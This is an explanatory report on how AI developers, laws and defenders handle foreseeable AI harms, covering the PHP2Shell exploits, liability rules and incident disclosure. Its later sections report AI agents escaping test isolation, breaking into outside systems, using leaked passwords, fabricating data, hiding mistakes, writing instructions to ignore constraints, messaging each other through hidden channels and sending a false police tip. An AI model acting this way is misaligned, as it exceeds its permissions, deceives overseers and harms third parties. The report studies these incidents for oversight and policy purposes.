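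Bostrom and colleagues work out how much caution this requires in a simple model, where the true value of an action and each person's error both typically vary by about one unit. If only one person can act, they should do so if they estimate the value to be above zero. If two people can act, each should do so only if their estimate is above 0.54, and if four can, only if it is above 1. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* adds that people who take account of what others do are less exposed to the problem. A developer who learns that nine rivals tested a similar model and kept it private has good reason to reconsider releasing its own. But companies seldom announce the models they decided not to release, so a developer may not know that anyone else considered releasing a similar one.

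*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that acting alone does more good than harm. The model supports part of this. If a release would be beneficial, excessive caution is very unlikely to stop all ten developers. Giving every developer a veto creates the opposite problem. If each of the ten has a 10% chance of wrongly opposing a beneficial release, there is a 65% chance that at least one blocks it.

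A majority vote would avoid both problems. With ten independent voters who are each wrong 10% of the time, a majority would be wrong only about once in 7,000 decisions. But AI developers do not vote on one another's releases, and a rival that lost such a vote could ignore it. The curse is also milder when a developer can reverse the release, as with a model in an app. Once one company publishes the weights, people can get the model even if the other nine hold back.

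### Reasonable users and bad results for the group

People can also make one another worse off when nobody is malicious or mistaken about the technology. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied this in *Worse Together*, using AI agents that acted for different people but drew on the same limited resource. In one simulation, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget. In others, patients needed urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, programmers had to get their code approved before a deadline, or groups shared a food order or a holiday booking.

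The researchers compared a single agent serving everyone with a team in which each person had their own agent. They tested up to five models in 77 scenarios. The single agent produced better results for the group in all four settings, even when the separate agents could message one another. The table gives the results for two Anthropic models in three of the settings.

| Shared resource | Model | One agent for everyone | Separate agents that could communicate |
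|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| Computing budget | Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for approving code | Claude Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| Queue for approving code | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | Claude Opus 5 | 84% | 71% |
| Clinic calendar | Claude Sonnet 5 | 74% | 65% |

The budget and queue figures are shares of the highest value possible. The clinic figures are the share of urgent cases in which the agents booked the patient in time and found a new appointment for the patient who had to move.

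With the computing budget, no agent took responsibility for deciding whose work mattered most. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other people's jobs without asking about four to seven times per trial, while Claude Opus 5 agents never did. Trials with this interference usually had better total results, so a good result for the group could still be unfair to the person whose job was cancelled.

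Simple rules solved much of the problem. Paliskara and colleagues told the clinic's agents to book a same-day visit for urgent patients, act on information from relatives and finish the booking before ending the call. Success rose to 95% for Claude Opus 5 and 92% for Claude Sonnet 5, and both then did better than the single agent. In the computing budget setting, adding an agent to direct the others improved results at every team size. However, the rules that worked differed by setting, so someone had to study each problem before writing them.

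These were simulations, and the researchers made the resources scarce on purpose. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) suggests that the outcome depends on scarcity. In its model, more sophisticated agents made overloading worse when a resource was scarce, but overloading almost disappeared when it was plentiful. Individual users can do little about the scarcity or the rules, however careful they are, so the clinic or company that runs the shared system has to deal with both.

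### Stopping harm after someone has used AI

People who favour wide access have a good answer to the concern that rare misuse adds up. The 12 people who got past OpenAI's safeguards have not yet harmed anybody. Many would-be criminals lack the skill, money or patience to carry out the rest of a plan, and some of the people OpenAI caught misusing GPT-3 only wanted it for spam. Others can still block the harm later. Defenders have AI too, and one repair to a widely used program can protect millions of computers.

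Bernardi and colleagues turned this kind of reasoning into a framework. They describe a chain that runs from the development of an AI capability to its spread, its harmful use, the first harm and the wider damage. Companies and governments usually try to intervene at the beginning, by limiting what a model can do or who can have it. Bernardi and colleagues call for more "adaptation", meaning measures that reduce the damage after a capability has already spread. There are three kinds:

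- Avoidance makes the harmful use less likely. To discourage criminals from sending fraudulent emails to a company's staff, the company could make staff contact details harder to find, and courts could punish the fraud.
- Defence stops the harmful use from succeeding. The company could train its staff to recognise such emails and let very few people open its most sensitive files.
- Remedy limits the damage once a criminal has got in. The company could have placed false documents among the real ones, so that the stolen files are less useful.

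They give several reasons for relying more on adaptation. Training a powerful model keeps getting cheaper. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Restrictions therefore have to cover more and more small developers. Safeguards can fail, and can also block useful work, such as answering a student's questions about viruses.

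Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as a society's capacity to keep adapting, which means repeatedly identifying and assessing risks, choosing among possible responses, carrying them out, and measuring whether they work. They warn that this cycle can be slow. Governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and AI's effects are often less direct than those of cigarettes.

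Several barriers together can be very effective. If avoidance, defence and remedy each stopped half of the harm that reached them, the 12 dangerous people would cause only one or two serious harms (12 × 0.5³ = 1.5). But these 12 have already beaten safeguards that stopped 1,188 others, so they are probably more skilled or more determined than the others, and better at getting past the next barrier too. AI may also supply some of the skill that people used to lack. The reply is therefore strongest for crimes that still require a lot of work away from a computer.

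Bernardi and colleagues offer their framework as a way to think of responses, and they take no position on how well particular ones work.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

A recent emergency is a partial test. In 2026, security researchers used AI models to check the code of PHP, a programming language that runs on the servers behind about 70% of websites. They found two flaws, soon nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker take control of a server without logging in.

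Defenders had made some preparations. In May the PHP Foundation (2026), which funds work on the language, had used a grant to set up a security team. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, had planned for the release of the patches (software updates that fix a flaw), which PHP's developers scheduled for 21 October.

Keeping the flaws secret until the patches were out would have been a form of avoidance, in Bernardi and colleagues' terms, but it did not work. According to comments Tsai (2026) collected in *PHP2Shell*, people were already discussing a leak before the patches were released. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that Amazon later found somebody had tried to use the flaws on 17 October.

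Defenders then had to act very fast. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes, and millions by the following day. Some owners closed their websites while they installed the patches, and banks and airlines in Japan took services offline. But the flaws proved harder to use than the BSI had expected, and officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had seen no successful attack by 22 October, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026).

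By 26 October nobody had reported mass exploitation. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that one research group's decoy servers and sensors had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 internet addresses, only 171 of which had moved from probing to sending harmful code. Another researcher recorded 35 successful break-ins on decoy servers he had made unusually easy to attack. Two security companies had announced real break-ins and then withdrawn the claims.

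On 25 October, a day before the reassuring reports, the Israeli security company Dream had already observed an attack that used the PHP flaws. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) reported on 28 October that the attacker, who had suspected links to China, had combined these flaws with an older one in the Linux operating system. The attacker started from about 19,000 firewalls (devices that protect a network), narrowed these to 240 targets, and took over 25 servers, three of them in an environment affiliated with the US government.

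This attacker probably had help from AI. Dream found Claude Code installed on the attacker's equipment, along with a hacking tool set up to use the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi. Its researchers also thought the style of nearly 40 scripts pointed to AI assistance. The evidence doesn't show how much the AI contributed, but it suggests the attacker didn't depend on any one supplier. If Anthropic had closed the account, the Chinese models might still have been available.

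Greig (2026) notes in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* that the security company GreyNoise had counted at least six successful uses of the flaws by 29 October. So few successes among millions of attempts support the view that most attackers are unskilled. But one capable group built its own version of the attack and did more harm than the hundreds of others whose requests had reached the decoys.

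Patching also protected some people better than others. PHP's developers fixed four recent versions on 21 October, but the firewalls that Dream described ran an older version, so their owners presumably had to wait for the manufacturer. Alspach (2026), in *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation*, points out that how quickly an organisation can respond may depend heavily on its size. On 23 November, Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell’s Attack Path*, reported another PHP flaw that gave attackers the same route, so one round of patching did not end the problem.

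In December, *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) asked whether the security industry had overreacted. The millions of attempts and the break-ins on decoy servers show that the danger was real. However, many servers run outdated versions of PHP, and attackers would probably have broken into large numbers of them if quick patching had been the main protection. The difficulty of using the flaws therefore probably prevented much of the harm, and defenders could not have counted on that beforehand. By 26 October, one security company had already built a more reliable version of the attack, which it kept private.

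There may also be break-ins that nobody has found. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities, but that doesn't show whether any attack succeeded. CISA noted at the time that the list also covers failed attempts (Greig, 2026, *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts*).

### How much time defenders have

Once attackers know about a particular flaw, defenders may have only days to respond. One research team built a working PHP attack in less than a day, and CISA gave federal agencies three days to install the patches. Defenders have longer to prepare for a new AI ability because it takes time to spread from the best models to cheap ones that nobody monitors.

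Several trends help to estimate how long. Epoch AI, a research group, found in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given test score has been falling about 13-fold a year. METR estimated in November 2026 that the length of software task that AI can complete successfully half the time is doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best commercial ones.

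| Months behind the best models | How much longer a task the best models can complete | How far the cost of a given score falls in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 times | 1.9-fold |
| 6 | 3.2 times | 3.6-fold |
| 12 | 10 times | 13-fold |

Suppose open-weight models are six months behind. METR found that the best public models can handle tasks of up to 27 hours, so open-weight models would manage about eight and a half. Six months later, open-weight models would reach 27 hours and the best models about 86. Defenders with the best models would stay ahead, but they would have only six months to prepare for each new level of ability before anyone could download a model that had it.

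Defenders have some more time against poorer attackers, who must wait for costs to fall. If a harmful project needs $10,000 of computing when it first becomes possible, it would need about $2,800 after six months, $770 after a year and $59 after two years. A government could afford it on the first day, and a criminal gang perhaps within months. On these assumptions, defenders would have about half a year before an ability is beyond any supplier's control, and one or two years before nearly everybody can afford it.

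This estimate is rough. Epoch AI's figure is an average, and the cost of one science test fell about 750-fold in under 18 months. METR mostly measures software tasks, which may be a poor guide to fraud or biology. Open-weight models may also be closer to the best models in some abilities than in others.

Defenders also get this time only if they have the best models before attackers do. Bernardi and colleagues recommend releasing advanced models in stages for this reason, and suggest that defenders could use the strongest systems to find and fix flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker, widely available ones. If a company instead gives everyone its newest model on the same day, defenders' only advantage is that its safeguards limit what attackers can do with it, and that advantage lasts only until an open-weight model catches up.

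A six-month lead helps defenders most where one repair can permanently remove a weakness. Programmers can use the time to fix many of the flaws that next year's cheap models would be able to find. The lead helps less against scams, because no single repair can stop people from being deceived.

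## What makes developers act on a harm they foresee?

The publisher of an open-weight model has to deal with a danger before release. In October 2026, for example, the Chinese company Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from the training data and simulated practice tasks for its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report, Moonshot did not want to publish weights that would extend what AI can do in a cyberattack.

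Moonshot measured the effect of its precautions with a test in which a model has to find and exploit flaws in software. The model scored 90.5% without the precautions and 81% with them. But its predecessor had scored only 33%, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The new model therefore kept about five-sixths of the improvement in hacking ability, and people who download it can try to train the missing skills back in.

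Moonshot made the model somewhat less useful to defenders, who also need to find flaws. It tried to preserve the model's general programming skills, which probably matter to far more customers. A week earlier, China had proposed banning exports of technology that uses AI to generate malicious software, and restricting tools that find flaws automatically. Moonshot may have acted because it foresaw the harm, because it expected tighter rules, or both.

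While testing unreleased models, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, the companies said they had told the US government about the findings, restricted access to them and decided not to publish their methods. They also promised more safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

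The companies gave up scientific credit, and honest cryptographers may find the models less helpful. The companies must also replace the weak cryptography in their own systems by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned. But they continued the research because they think adversaries would make similar discoveries anyway. They depend on this cryptography themselves, so they had more reason to act than if the harm had fallen only on strangers.

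OpenAI also acted on a forecast about Astra, one of its models. It first judged that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for severe risks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that by 1 September 2026, more tests had convinced the company that Astra had reached that level. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore had to add stronger safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of its new monitoring at about 20%.

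In all three cases, tests had already demonstrated the dangerous ability. Managers can defend an expensive precaution more easily by citing a hacking score or a mathematical weakness than by citing a few testers' unease.

### Acting after a surprise

OpenAI strengthened its monitoring partly in response to a security breach by its own models in July 2026. It was testing the models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards when they got past the controls that isolated them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of the model-sharing website Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

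In another surprise, on 20 September, an agent in training found a gap in OpenAI's filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and used it to contact a public chatbot. The agent's search tool gave it only an offline copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet".

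OpenAI abandoned that training run. It also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, as described in its *Managing frontier AI risk*. This was its second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

OpenAI must have foreseen this kind of problem, since it restricted the agent's internet access and monitored it. The monitoring worked. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, reports that the system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. But OpenAI had not expected the gap in its restrictions.

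The pause lasted 11 days. On METR's trend, the length of task AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months. If OpenAI made no progress during the pause while its rivals kept to that trend, the rivals would have gained about 7% (2^(11/110) ≈ 1.07), which is a real but small setback for OpenAI. ChatGPT and the company's paid interface kept running. The pause therefore shows that OpenAI will delay research after a failure, but not that it would withdraw a popular product because of a forecast.

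Anthropic also made changes after incidents had happened. It reviewed more than 141,000 of its cybersecurity test runs and found three cases in which models had escaped from badly configured test environments. Two of the affected companies had not noticed anything until Anthropic told them. After the review, Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to security and reliability work and paused non-essential training.

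### Why a company may let a foreseen harm happen

A company can foresee a harm correctly and still lose money by preventing it. Suppose a company plans to add an image editor to its app. It thinks there is a 50% chance that people will use the editor on a large scale to undress others in photos, which would do $200 million of harm. The expected harm is $100 million. Safeguards that prevented this misuse would cost $20 million in engineering, delay and lost users.

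The safeguards are worthwhile for society. But if the company would bear only 10% of the harm, through bad publicity and lost customers, it would spend $20 million to save itself $10 million. The safeguards pay for themselves only if the company bears at least 20% of the harm. More foresight won't change the decision, because the company already knows what is likely to happen.

Competition makes this worse. If a rival would win many of the company's customers during the delay, the safeguards might cost $50 million, and they would pay for themselves only if the company bore at least half the harm. OpenAI has said that its own pause hurt its competitive position and that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). In October 2026 it asked governments to help slow frontier development with measures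 that "shift incentives". A company can also exaggerate this pressure to excuse a choice it wanted to make anyway.

Wanting to please users can have the same effect. OpenAI launched the sycophantic GPT-4o update partly because users seemed to like it, although some testers were uneasy. A company that judges its products by usage will tend to see safeguards as a loss, because users notice refusals but rarely notice prevented harms.

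### OpenAI's decision about persuasion tests

Companies also decide which dangers to look for. In April 2025 OpenAI said it would stop assessing before release whether its models could persuade or manipulate people, for example to swing an election. Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company planned to rely instead on rules against using its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and on monitoring for violations.

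An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI thought this was reasonable. He said that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release, and that its dangers are less clear-cut than those of helping with a weapon or a cyberattack. The expected wave of AI disinformation had not arrived in the 2024 elections, which gives this view some support. Persuasion can also be good for people. Researchers at Cornell and MIT had found that talking to a chatbot could lead people to question conspiracy theories.

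Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that helps people detect manipulated media, called the change a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on technology policy, said it ignored context, since persuasion may be much more dangerous for children or people who know little about AI. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies would give a risk lower priority just as their models were getting close to posing it.

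Monitoring can reveal what tests miss, as OpenAI learned when customers used GPT-3 for medical spam. But it works only if the company can recognise manipulation, and influence operators try to look like ordinary users. Monitoring also begins only after the model is public. Nine days after updating its framework, OpenAI began releasing the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. The old persuasion tests might not have caught its sycophancy, because they were designed to detect a different problem.

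The same update let OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, which focuses on extreme risks, saw this as part of a race to the bottom. The clause allows a careless developer to lower the standard for a more careful one. But one company's strict standard may do little to protect the public if everyone can use the rival's model.

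OpenAI has since returned manipulation to one of its lists, the *Frontier Governance Framework*'s four severe risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. But OpenAI sets out levels of danger for only the other three. It still argues that monitoring after release may be the best way to deal with manipulation, so the 2025 report remains broadly accurate.

### What the law expects a developer to foresee

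In many countries, the victim of a careless developer can sue for negligence. The victim generally has to show that the developer had a duty to take care, took less care than a reasonable developer would have, and so caused a foreseeable kind of harm. It doesn't matter whether this developer actually foresaw it. American courts sometimes decide whether a precaution was reasonable with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if:

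B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. For the image editor, B is $20 million and P × L is $100 million, so the company should have added the safeguards. If its staff had estimated the probability at 5%, P × L would have been $10 million and the safeguards would have looked too expensive. A court would then have to decide whether a careful developer could have made that estimate.

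This would be hard to defend. Developers had already built apps such as DeepNude to undress people in photos, and Anderljung and Hazell warned in 2023 that people could use image models this way. The company might have more success arguing that its users were to blame. Courts are often reluctant to hold one person responsible for another's deliberate wrongdoing, but they are more willing to do so when the risk of that wrongdoing is what made the first person's conduct negligent.

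Negligence law can discourage people from writing down what they foresee, because a victim's lawyers may later use an internal warning as evidence. But ignorance is a poor defence when the danger is well known. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) notes that, in their own reports, developers now treat a major AI-enabled terrorist attack as a credible concern. After such an attack, a developer could not easily claim that nobody in its position would have foreseen it.

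The EU's AI Act, by contrast, imposes duties before anyone has suffered harm. The provider of a "high-risk" system must assess the dangers of its intended use and of its "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Using an image editor to undress people in photos fits that phrase well, since the editor isn't meant for this but people can be expected to try it. However, the Act's high-risk categories cover uses such as hiring, credit and policing. An ordinary image editor would usually fall outside them, so its provider would not have to make this assessment, and any limit on undressing would have to come from another rule.

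The Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The duties for most high-risk systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

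Laws on the most advanced models focus on disasters. OpenAI wrote its governance framework to comply with California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The framework covers "foreseeable and material" risks, including any risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. People could use an image editor to humiliate a million others, one at a time, without coming near either threshold.

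### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a company must pay for harm it causes even if it was neither careless nor malicious. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea*, compares this to the rule many places have for owners of dangerous animals. If a tiger hurts someone, its owner is responsible, whatever precautions they took.

The main attraction of strict liability is that victims don't need to prove what the company knew or should have known, when most of the evidence is in the company's own files. The people whom the image editor undressed would have to show only that it made the pictures and that the pictures harmed them. Suppose victims who suffered $40 million of the $100 million in harm could win a negligence case, and those who suffered $70 million of it could win under strict liability. Either payout would justify safeguards that cost $20 million. But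 if competition raised the cost to $50 million, only strict liability would make them worthwhile.

Strict liability also removes the advantage of not looking for dangers, since the company pays whether or not it has written a warning. And it makes a company consider whether to release a product at all, because the company must pay even for harm that reasonable care doesn't prevent. Under negligence, a developer who takes reasonable care pays nothing for that harm, however large.

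Kahn summarizes the objections to strict liability, which are that it might not work, could curtail open-source AI and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. It would certainly work poorly against developers who can't pay. A hobbyist with $50,000 can't lose more than that, even if their model does $100 million of harm. Strict liability would also do little about harms such as damage to public debate, where no single person has a clear claim.

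The objection about open-source AI is stronger. The publisher of an open-weight model would be liable for what strangers do with copies that it can't monitor or withdraw, and a small publisher might reasonably decide not to release one. People who think such releases are too risky may see this as the purpose of the rule. But the rule would also deter publishers from releasing useful and fairly harmless models unless lawmakers set a threshold.

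AI companies might move into their customers' businesses because they would rather control a product than pay for someone else's mistakes with it. In the earlier homework helper example, OpenAI might stop renting its model to the small firm and sell its own homework helper to schools. OpenAI could then fix faults more easily, but schools would have fewer suppliers.

The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). That seems to cover the break-in at Hugging Face, but it may not cover the image editor, which does exactly what its user asks. The bill was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer in early December 2026, and even if Congress passed it, most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

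### Where rules have changed conduct

There is good evidence that rules change what companies write. OpenAI had dropped manipulation from its own framework but included it in the one it wrote for regulators. However, companies can write about a risk without reducing it, and OpenAI did not resume testing for manipulation before release. Likewise, companies' warnings to investors about cyberattacks became more common but less informative after official guidance.

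The Grok scandal provides some evidence of how the law affects developers' conduct. X limited part of its promised restrictions to places where the images were illegal, so the law affected at least what the company promised. But Grok still made most of the images that reporters requested, and a rule may do little if nobody checks whether a company follows it.

An older example is the American law that lets cardholders dispute unauthorised charges above $50, which leaves card companies with most of the cost of fraud. Anderljung and Hazell say this rule gives financial institutions a reason to invest in security. Although criminals commit the fraud, card companies can do more than their customers to stop it. AI developers are in a similar position with some kinds of misuse. But the publisher of an open-weight model can't see or reverse misuse the way a bank can see and reverse a suspicious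 payment.

The benefits of strict liability in AI are still only predictions. No country has applied it to frontier developers for long enough to compare their conduct before and after. The best test would be to check whether developers who became liable delayed more releases or spent more on safeguards than similar developers who did not.

### Reporting incidents

Regulators, courts and other developers can't respond to incidents they don't know about. In early September 2026, researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective revealed that OpenAI's agents had written on outside websites, including about 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode,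 and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour.

Reuters found that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki incident for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The EU code that OpenAI had signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but a wiki full of agents' messages did not clearly count as either. Reporting rules often have this weakness because the people who write the categories also have to foresee what will go wrong.

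OpenAI published its framework on 16 September along with reports on six more cases, none of which involved a released product. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, and Constantin (2026), in *Not solved*, describe them:

- A model in the Astra family added unauthorised instructions to the summaries it wrote for itself during long tasks, including some to ignore its constraints. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.
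- GPT-5.6 Sol, during its training, wrote instructions to hide mistakes and invent missing data.
- A model searched for leaked passwords to online services, found one and used it to look for companies' earnings. When it still could not find the figures, it made them up.
- Models uploaded data to public file-sharing sites without asking the user, so that they could cite it or search for an image.
- Models in separate training tasks used an internal software store as a message board to exchange questions and answers.
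- Agents working together put a workbook on public websites to share it, although their instructions were to use only local files.

Under the framework, any employee can flag a suspected case, and an employee who is overruled can take it to senior leaders. OpenAI says it will report straightforward cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, especially those involving other organisations, can take longer, and legal or security concerns can delay any report.

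These deadlines would be a large improvement. The earliest of the six cases dates from October 2025, about 11 months before the public learned of it. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes all six as behaviour observed in the previous six months, so the company may have taken several months to notice some of them. The deadlines can't shorten that delay, because they start only after somebody flags a case.

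OpenAI also warned that the cases don't show how often its models misbehave, as Kobie (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. Outsiders would need to know how many runs OpenAI had examined to work that out. Because the framework is voluntary, a company that reports honestly can look worse than a rival that stays silent.

Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, blamed the incidents on weak internal controls and models that had improved faster than the company expected. Many security experts thought basic precautions could have prevented a lot of the incidents. If the experts are right, better forecasts of what AI can do would have helped less than ordinary security work.

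Governments have started to require more of developers. In October 2026 Anthropic revealed that one of its internal agents had tried to fill in US visa applications and had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Neither had much effect, but Anthropic told the authorities only months later, apparently because it had just found the incidents in old records. Kahn reports that the White House then ordered frontier AI companies to disclose any known incidents of this kind immediately and to help repair the damage. The order makes it harder for a company to keep quiet about incidents it knows of, but gives it no new reason to search its records for others.

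### When to restrict a capability

Reporting and liability mostly leave developers free to decide what to release. Anderljung and Hazell argue that it is sometimes right to restrict a capability, by limiting what a model can do or who can use it. They think this is warranted when other measures are not enough, the potential harm is large, and the restriction can target misuse without blocking much legitimate use.

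Developers usually prefer to act after the misuse, when the user's intent is clearer. But acting afterward is a poor substitute for prevention when the harm is sudden and severe, which is why governments restrict the ingredients of chemical weapons rather than relying only on punishing attackers.

To compare the benefits and costs of a restriction, Anderljung and Hazell multiply two ratios:

(misuses ÷ uses) × (harm per misuse ÷ value per use)

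(share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses wrongly caught) × (effect on each misuse ÷ effect on each use)

A result above 1 means the harm the restriction prevents outweighs the value it destroys. Suppose the image editor has one abusive request for every 50 honest ones, and each abusive request does 30 times as much harm as an honest one does good. The first ratio is 0.6 (1/50 × 30), so the editor does more good than harm overall. Removing it would be a mistake, because that would stop all honest use along with all misuse, which makes the second ratio 1 and the result 0.6.

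If a filter blocks 90% of abusive requests and 3% of honest ones, the second ratio is 30 and the result is 18, so the filter is well worth having. If it blocked 20% of abusive requests and 15% of honest ones, the result would be 0.8, and the filter would do more harm than good. The case for a restriction can therefore depend as much on its accuracy as on how bad the misuse is.

Early image filters were inaccurate. Anderljung and Hazell point out that a filter might block a harmless request that mentions "breast stroke", but allow a bloody scene if the user asks for a horse lying in red liquid. They expected such filters to block more honest requests than abusive ones. It is much easier to justify restricting an app like DeepNude. Its main purpose is to make fake nude images of people without their consent, so society would lose almost nothing even if it were banned completely.

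Software that designs medicines is useful, but its misuse could be catastrophic. The program at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals listed more than 40,000 toxins within hours on a 2015 laptop. Like the company's own researchers, Anderljung and Hazell favour offering such software through a controlled interface. They add that the interface could block very toxic results and record who requested what. Researchers working on antidotes could apply for full access. A capable attacker could still build a similar program, because the company used public data and software, but a controlled interface would reduce the number of people able to misuse such software.

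Moonshot's decision about Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly meets the three conditions. Nobody can monitor people who run downloaded copies, cyberattacks can do great damage, and the company removed some hacking ability while trying to keep the model's other programming skills. It could have removed more, but programmers need some of the same knowledge to write secure software.

Fraudulent emails are much harder to target because they look so much like ordinary ones. Anderljung and Hazell therefore suggest that developers keep the strongest language models behind an interface and record suspicious requests. The developer could then investigate someone who repeatedly asks for messages that would suit a fraud, without having to refuse everyone who wants help with a persuasive email.
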